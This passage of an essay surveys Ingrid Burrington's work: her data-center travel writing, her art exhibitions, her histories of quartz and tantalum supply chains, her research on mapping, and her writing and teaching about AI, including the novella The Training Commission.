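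She traces the location to the Cold War, relying on *Internet Alley*, a history by Paul Ceruzzi. Tysons Corner, Virginia, was far enough from Washington to be relatively safe in a nuclear attack and close enough to reach by road. In 1952 it got a microwave tower, the first of several relays between the capital and secret bunkers. Highways brought office parks, which filled with defense contractors and later with network companies such as AOL. MAE-East opened there too, though Burrington's 2014 essay had put it in Loudoun, the next county. By 2006, when Amazon began selling cloud services, it could rent older data centers nearby instead of building its own.

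Intelligence agencies and data centers are near each other in Virginia because of this shared history, and Burrington doesn't treat their proximity as a conspiracy. The government is also an Amazon customer, though she had less evidence of how much that influenced where Amazon built. The CIA's $600 million contract with Amazon in 2013 was for services inside the agency's own data centers. Her best clue, in the 2014 essay, was that Amazon's job advertisements for technicians required a top-secret clearance in Ashburn but not in other cities.

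Burrington was careful to give the source when she wrote that up to 70 percent of the world's internet traffic passes through the area, "as the Loudon county economic-development board cheerfully notes in its marketing materials." People have since repeated the figure, usually without mentioning the board. The University of Washington's *Friday Harbor周五港* (2026) still gives it as a plain fact.

Burrington concluded that it was easier to find an Amazon data center than to learn how much of the internet ran on Amazon's machines or how they affected the environment. That is still largely true. According to SourceMaterial's *Amazon's hidden data centres* (2025), the company has never disclosed how many data centers it operates or how much energy and water they use. Leaked documents showed twice as many data centers as earlier reports had.

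In May 2015, Burrington wrote an article for *The Nation* about predictive policing, asking, as she had in Utah, how it came about. According to Data & Society's summary, the article covers the history of the term, the pressures that push police forces toward data, and the reasons to worry about the practice. She has also written for *The Verge*, *Vice*, *San Francisco Arts Quarterly* and OpenNews Source.

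### Tourist or pilgrim

The drive belongs to a genre that Burrington distrusts. Its model is the "hacker tourist" essay that Neal Stephenson wrote for *Wired* in 1996, after traveling across three continents to follow the laying of what was then the world's longest cable. Burrington, who would rather be a pilgrim than a conquering hero, told Whitney that the genre's attitude was "Behold, I found it" and connected it with colonial conquest.

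In *Cloud and Field*, Shannon Mattern (2016) similarly criticized the artists and designers she calls "Cloud explorers." One London studio was selling places on an expedition to South America's lithium fields for £1,900 plus airfare. She thought that such trips turn the fieldworker into a hero, and that some explorers pay little attention to the people who live and work in these places, or see them only as crowds and corporations.

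Burrington does well on the first count. She arrives late, misses an exit and turns her rental car back from a dirt road. She finds warehouses and describes them as warehouses. In Virginia she admitted that she would probably see only "a building or some cable markings if I'm lucky." She also credits the people who got there before her, including Ceruzzi and the reporter Kashmir Hill.

She does less well on the second. In Altoona she names the managers and listens to them, but her article on Bluffdale quotes nobody who lives there. She drives through a half-built suburb, passes a church and imagines the filmmaker Werner Herzog narrating. She calls the desert to the west a "wasteland" with "enough empty space" for weapons testing, although the Goshute people have lived there for centuries. Several of the articles also call the trip a "vision quest," a term for a Native American rite of passage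 and an odd choice for a writer who objects to colonial adventure stories. The Utah article is sharp about the Homestead Act and the belief that the West's water would never run out, so she was clearly thinking about conquest. She had only a few hours in most places, too little time to learn from the residents.

### Two views of one site

While *The Atlantic* was running the series, Burrington and Dan Williams were showing work in *Big Bang Data*, an exhibition at Somerset House in London that ran from December 2015 to March 2016.

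*Reconnaissance*, her exhibition at the NOME gallery in Berlin from September to November 2016, dealt directly with data centers. It included lenticular prints, which work like postcards that change when you tilt them. The printer cuts two pictures into thin strips, alternates them and covers them with ridged plastic. Each ridge is a lens that directs one picture to the left and the other to the right, so a viewer walking past sees one picture change into the other.

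Burrington's prints use before-and-after satellite views of data centers and similar sites. Shipwright noted that Google Maps had obscured some of these places for years with deliberate "glitches," and that the prints almost look like glitches themselves when seen from straight ahead, where the two views mix. One print, *Stennis Space Station (30.386088, -89.628402)*, is a meter square. Its title includes the coordinates of the site, in southern Mississippi, so anyone can look it up.

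The before-and-after format suits her argument because it shows that a place has a history, but it leaves out most of that history. Burrington discussed this problem in the exhibition catalog with Charlie Loyd, a satellite-imagery specialist at the mapping company Mapbox. People who see two pictures of the same ground tend to assume that one led naturally to the other. A pair of pictures of Bluffdale would show desert and then a data center, but not the water deal.

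She had doubts about the view from above as well. She told Shipwright that it lends itself to an "infrastructural sublime," which can make a system look too big for anyone to understand. Her complaint about Stephenson was similar. She used the satellite view anyway, saying, "I think it's worth sitting in the tension of it." Her articles are a good corrective to the prints because they show her on the ground, usually lost or looking at a fence.

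Two New York exhibitions followed in 2017. In March, Fridman Gallery held *Evidentiary Realism*, a group show of artists who work with documents and other evidence. In April, the Ace Hotel's gallery showed *To Serve the National Interest*, which Rhizome announced as an installation of new collaborative work by Burrington, the artist Josh Begley and the investigative reporter Seth Freed Wessler.

### Public awareness of data centers

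The reception of the series supports Burrington's 2026 remark that ten years earlier she had to explain what a data center was. In January 2016 the newsletter NextDraft, in *Your Cloud Atlas*, introduced her trip to Virginia with the question "So where the hell is this cloud?" National newspapers were still explaining this in 2021, when the Christian Science Monitor's *How your cloud data ended up in one Virginia county* told readers that the cloud was "somewhere very specific." It reported that the spread of data centers had brought the county 12,000 jobs and billions in tax revenue, and that some residents disliked the changes.

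Data centers have since become much bigger. The University of Washington lists a wave of AI campuses since 2025, in places such as Memphis, Abilene and rural Louisiana, that each need about a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. New Lines Magazine's *The AI Boom Sparks a Rural Rebellion in Utah* reports that a project backed by the investor Kevin O'Leary set off a revolt in Box Elder County, which had seemed a perfect place for a data center. Burrington wrote about the industry's power, water and backup generators in 2015, but nothing connects the revolt to her work.

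## Silicon, magic and the stories told about computers

The servers in a data center run on silicon chips. People often say that silicon comes from sand, and Burrington spent several years checking that claim. In *From War Crystals to Ordinary Sand* (2024), published in the *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing*, she asks where the makers of the first silicon transistors got their raw material. A transistor is a tiny electronic switch or amplifier, and a modern chip can have billions of them. The article began as a chapter of her master's thesis and is the only peer-reviewed article on her résumé.

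### Ordinary sand and Brazilian quartz

The sand story is partly true. The Computer History Museum's *Switching to Silicon* puts silicon at 28 percent of the Earth's crust by weight, second only to oxygen, and much of the world's sand is quartz, a compound of the two. Early marketing for silicon electronics described silicon as "found in ordinary sand." But small amounts of other elements change how silicon conducts electricity, so manufacturers need very pure ingredients. Burrington points out that making wafers, the thin discs that chips are built on, takes silicon dioxide of a purity rarely found in any natural deposit, "let alone on a typical beach."

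Manufacturers therefore look for high-purity quartz. UDaily's *UD doctoral student examines the historical role of natural materials*, a university news story about the article, describes it as the raw material for silicon. The OECD, writing about today's industry, calls it vital for crucibles, the pots in which manufacturers melt silicon. Impurities in a crucible can contaminate the silicon.

Burrington told Whitney that the transistor companies' papers are scattered across several archives, if they survive at all, and that "nobody kept receipts" on where materials came from in the 1960s. So she started with the Second World War, when the US government paid to develop mines abroad and kept records of the spending, now at the National Archives in College Park, Maryland. She combined these with old newspapers, quartz vendors' catalogs, company documents from the Internet Archive and research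 on the laboratory equipment that transistor makers used.

Quartz was in demand during the war because military radios needed it for their oscillators, circuits that produce a steady signal at one frequency. A slice of quartz bends slightly when a circuit applies a voltage to it, and it produces a voltage when it bends, so it can keep vibrating at a rate set by its size and cut. This steady vibration holds the radio on its channel. The United States invested in Brazilian quartz mines and the roads to reach them. According to Burrington, the miners were largely Indigenous men who picked out crystals one at a time with hand tools and judged their quality. The wartime press celebrated Brazilian quartz, which makes the later talk of ordinary sand look odd.

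Burrington told UDaily she could say "with reasonable confidence" that the quartz for a computer chip in the late 1950s probably came from Brazil. Government records are good evidence that Americans invested in Brazilian quartz during the war, and she infers that transistor makers were still using the same supply a decade later. This is reasonable, since the mines and dealers already existed. Catalogs can show what vendors sold, and laboratory equipment what grade of quartz a process needed, but neither can show what a particular company bought. Receipts from an early transistor maker for quartz from somewhere else would weaken her inference.

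Around 1974, American buyers switched to quartz from Spruce Pine, North Carolina. New separation technology let companies extract quartz from large amounts of rock there, so they no longer depended on miners finding good crystals by hand. Brazil was also trying to limit exports and get foreign buyers to build factories in the country, which the buyers didn't want to do. Others now worry about relying on the United States as a supplier. The OECD reports that China makes 95 percent of the world's solar-grade polysilicon but depends on the United States for high-purity quartz.

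### Tantalum and the Congo

Burrington's thesis, *War crystals, everlasting metal, and space-time annihilation* (2023), also covers tantalum, a metal used in capacitors, which store electric charge. Wartime buying for communications equipment changed how American firms sourced tantalum, as it did with quartz. The thesis traces the tantalum mainly to the Belgian Congo, and Burrington told Whitney that some also came from Brazil.

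She took up the subject because she was dissatisfied with how people explain "conflict minerals," the metals whose sale has helped fund armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Some accounts suggest the problem began when Apple needed parts for phones. Others go back to King Leopold II of Belgium, who ran the Congo as a private colony, and treat everything since as inevitable. Burrington found that American electronics firms were getting Congolese tantalum decades before the smartphone. She also says the trade fell off with the independence movement and the coup that followed, and that tantalum didn't become a commodity there again until the Congo Wars, in the 2000s. This history doesn't fit the Apple account, and the long gap makes the later trade look less inevitable than the Leopold account suggests.

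The thesis also examines the phrase "critical mineral," which governments use for materials they consider essential. Burrington traces it to the United States between the world wars, when technocracy (the idea that technical experts should govern) was popular and officials were working closely with business associations. She treats it as a political category rather than a geological one, since a mineral such as tantalum becomes critical when government officials decide that the country needs it.

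Some of these ideas were already in *A rare and toxic age* (2018), an essay she wrote for the software magazine Increment. It discusses a 2010 US rule that requires companies to report whether certain minerals in their products came from Congo or its neighbors. The rule sets no financial penalty for using these minerals and covers only that region. Burrington asked whether metal mined by children in Colombia would count as "conflict-free." The essay also praises *Rare Earth Frontiers*, a book by the geographer Julie Klinger, who became her adviser at Delaware.

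### Inventors and everyone else

Histories of the silicon transistor tend to start with an inventor. In the Computer History Museum's account, Gordon Teal of Texas Instruments announced at a 1954 conference, where his colleagues had been gloomy about silicon transistors, "I happen to have a few of them here." He then showed that heat stopped a record player with germanium transistors but not one with silicon.

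Burrington doesn't deny that people like Teal were important, but she told UDaily that they "would not have been able to do their work" without someone buying quartz from the miners in Brazil. That claim goes beyond her evidence, which shows only that the quartz was probably Brazilian. She also argues more broadly that 20th-century technology, often said to have connected the world, needed a connected world to begin with. The wartime mining records support this broader argument even if some transistor maker bought its quartz elsewhere.

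She told Whitney that the history of computing usually comes across as "this very American story," and that she wanted to tell a different one with "a really strong paper trail." Her main sources, though, are US government files, American newspapers and trade catalogs. These show more about what the US government paid for than about what the miners thought of the work.

Her dissertation, *Placing Technologies*, applies a similar approach to geospatial software, programs for analyzing and displaying map data. She posted notes online as she worked, including some on the map tile, one of the small square images that make up a web map. People often credit the tile to Google Maps and the Rasmussen brothers, who helped create it. In a passage quoted in The Map Room's *Exploring the History of Geospatial Software* (2025), she compares this to crediting Steve Jobs with the smartphone, which is "understandable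 but formally imprecise."

Most of the dissertation is about who pays for maps. Geospatial software is very useful but tends to earn low profits. All software needs maintenance, but a map also goes out of date whenever somebody builds a road or closes a bridge, so its makers have to keep collecting information about the physical world, sometimes all of it. Burrington argues that mapmakers rely on subsidies to cover the cost. The money often comes from governments, and also from carmakers and technology platforms funded by advertising. She writes in her notes that even when the public uses a map for free, most of the money changes hands between businesses.

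She interviewed software workers and studied archival media on desktop mapping programs, personal navigation technology, and free and open-source mapping software. *The history of web mapping* (2025) reproduces her early list of the labor involved. The list includes collecting data, setting standards, "actually super-hard and annoying math," and "being union-busted," which rarely appears in stories about who invented the web map.

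### Spell books and crystal balls

Programmers have long borrowed words from magic. An installation program is called a "wizard," and a program that runs in the background is called a "daemon." Burrington took the joke further in *The Realm of Rough Telepathy*, which she made with Meredith Whittaker, who then ran a research group at Google and later co-founded the AI Now Institute. They presented it on May 14, 2016, at Seven on Seven, a conference for which Rhizome pairs artists with technologists and asks each pair to make something.

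The two said they were researching the history of codes when they found a grimoire, or book of spells, in a little-known collection at the New York Public Library. They put its text on a website with sigils (magical symbols) inspired by the Elizabethan mathematician and occultist John Dee, which Burrington designed. The "Rough Telepathy" of the title was the internet. The guilds and runes in the text also stood for real things, and the guilds were ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names and internet addresses.

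The runes were IP addresses, the numbers that tell the network where to send data. The older system, IPv4, gives each address 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations, too few for all the devices now online. Its replacement, IPv6, uses 128 digits and allows far more. Artspace reported that Burrington and Whittaker told this as a legend about shifting addresses. *The Realm of Rough Telepathy*, a later version for the National Gallery of Victoria in Melbourne, includes sigils for a "Unique Rune of the Fourth Order," another "of the Sixth Order," and the peering agreement, a deal in which two networks exchange traffic.

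Burrington told Whitney she felt the project "landed a little flat" at the conference because the audience didn't know what the real things were. She and Whittaker were cracking up. Whittaker worked with the bodies that set internet standards, and people already joke that their members are old wizards. The reviews were kinder. Rhizome's *We Are Obsessed With You* (2016) found that the magical language made the jargon spooky but also, "bizarrely," more approachable, and praised a line about Silicon Valley's temples having "the drab chipperness of a rich man eager to be congratulated." Still, Burrington seems right about the audience, because someone who has never heard of ICANN can enjoy a story about guilds without learning that ICANN exists. *Networks of New York* avoids the problem by putting a plain explanation next to each drawing.

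In *Alchemy Studies* (2018), Burrington turned an iPhone into a crystal ball. NOME's *Alchemy Studies, 2018* (2018) describes how she "violently restructures" one all-seeing object of "divination and control" into another. Crystal balls were traditionally made of polished quartz, the mineral she later traced to Brazil. The joke depends on the phone being a lump of material that someone can break down and reshape, which is easy to forget when using it to look up answers.

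Although Burrington enjoys wizards, she told Whitney she doesn't love how treating technology as magic "becomes a way to justify or reinforce having power over other people." Her *Increment* essay on rare earths has a good example, comparing these metals to fairy dust because tiny amounts make electronics lighter, faster and stronger. When the journalist Brian Merchant had a company pulverize an iPhone 6 and analyze the powder, it identified 30 elements, but the rare earths cerium and neodymium were present in amounts too small to register.

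Burrington writes that rare earths, despite their name, are more plentiful as a group in the Earth's crust than copper or zinc. Places where governments and companies will accept the damage from mining them are much harder to find. The ores usually occur near uranium and thorium, and processors grind the rock to a fine powder and treat it with hot acid. At Bayan Obo in Inner Mongolia, which she said produced more than 90 percent of the world's supply, the radioactive waste went into lakes on former farmland and then into the Yellow River, a source of local drinking water.

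The belief that rare earth metals are scarce can help people justify a lot. The security contractor Erik Prince pitched the US Defense Department on a privatized war in Afghanistan, funded by rare earth mining, and presented the plan as protection against Chinese control of the market. The pitch apparently didn't get far.

The essay is less convincing when it connects the mines to social media. Burrington argues that both industries treat the harm they do as something that happens to other people somewhere else, and she admits the comparison is "heavy-handed." Many industries leave other people to bear the harm they cause, so we learn little about computers in particular from the resemblance.

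### What she has said about AI

The essay that accompanied the sigils in Melbourne, *Living with our Daemons*, begins with AI. In 2014 Elon Musk compared developing it to "summoning the demon," and technology writers scolded him for a misleading and frightening metaphor. Burrington took the metaphor seriously, noting that the computing term "daemon" came from MIT in 1963, where it referred to a thought experiment in physics, and that the daemons of ancient Greece were neither good nor evil in themselves.

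She was more worried about who calls things demons. Darren Wilson, the Missouri police officer who shot the unarmed teenager Michael Brown in 2014, told a grand jury that Brown looked "like a demon." Burrington argued that people with power, whether a gun or a billion-dollar fortune, often convince themselves that they have none, "summoning demons where there are mostly humans." This is a fair criticism of anyone who builds a technology and then talks as if it had arrived by itself. But Musk may still have been right to worry, because a company can be fully responsible for a machine and unable to control it.

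In spring 2018 she taught "Machine Learning and Art" at the Cooper Union with Sam Keene, who had wanted to teach with an artist. "I realized I had no idea how to grade art!" he says in The Cooper Union's *Collaborating in New Spaces* (2018). In one assignment, students used machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, to turn one form of media into another. An engineering student animated a photograph of the college's founder, Peter Cooper, so that his eyes crossed and rolled. Keene and Burrington required many projects to take physical form. For an alphabet book, one group chose a word and a picture for each letter and had software write the captions, so readers could compare what the students meant with what the program recognized.

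Her longest work about AI is *The Training Commission* (2019), a science fiction novella that she wrote with Brendan Byrne and sent out as an email newsletter. It started as a joke she made on Twitter. Byrne turned the joke into a short story, and she suggested that they expand it. Mozilla's *Keeping AI Accountable with Science Fiction, Documentaries, and Doodles (Plus $225,000)* (2018) announced a $25,000 award for the project, one of seven meant to highlight AI's unintended consequences. The newsletter had about 3,000 subscribers at its peak and at one point broke TinyLetter, the service that sent it.

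The story takes place after a second American civil war, known as "the Shitstorm." According to Boing Boing's *The Training Commission* (2019), machine-learning systems that misbehaved and were easy to abuse sparked the war, and a long digital blackout ended it. The country then holds a partly automated truth and reconciliation process and hands much of its government to algorithms, "to free the nation from the pain of governing itself," as Burrington and Byrne write in their introduction to *The Training Commission*, Vice's reprint of the first of six weekly installments. The narrator, a journalist named Aoife, is assigned to review a new museum wing about the reconciliation. According to the plot summary on a reader's blog, also titled *The Training Commission* (2019), she finds a document from the commission's archives that powerful people want to keep secret. Burrington and Byrne mixed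 the thriller with interviews with real experts on technology and human rights.

Burrington explained the politics behind it in a statement that Boing Boing quoted. She said that conversations about "AI accountability" are often "proxies for larger and harder conversations" about justice in a racist, capitalist society. Courts, for example, use software to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. People argue about how to make the software less biased, and she asked whether they want that or "a society without prisons." The question is useful, although defendants facing hearings now still have an interest in the software being fair.

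She also taught "Ethics in Computer Science" at the Cooper Union in 2019, 2024 and 2025. In February 2025, she wrote in Perfect Sentences that she had assigned an excerpt from Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, a history of Silicon Valley's ideals, along with two 1990s texts, "The Californian Ideology" and "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace." She wanted students to see that "all this could have been otherwise," and told them about Minitel, the French online service that predated the web. The message didn't quite have the effect she wanted on 20-year-olds who had known big technology companies as villains for most of their lives.

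Burrington does not appear to have taken a public position on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, or on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. She didn't discuss either in her September 2026 conversation with Whitney. She has talked about the end of the world in other contexts, including a June 2017 talk, listed by Data & Society, on apocalyptic visions and how people act on them. HOLO's *Writer Ingrid Burrington Situates “Don’t Look Up” in the Long Political History* (2022) quotes her remark that apocalypse is "a great way to flatten politics and power dynamics," because in real disasters people who are already suffering are hit hardest and others find ways to profit. She was writing about asteroid movies, so the remark is weak evidence of her views on AI risk.
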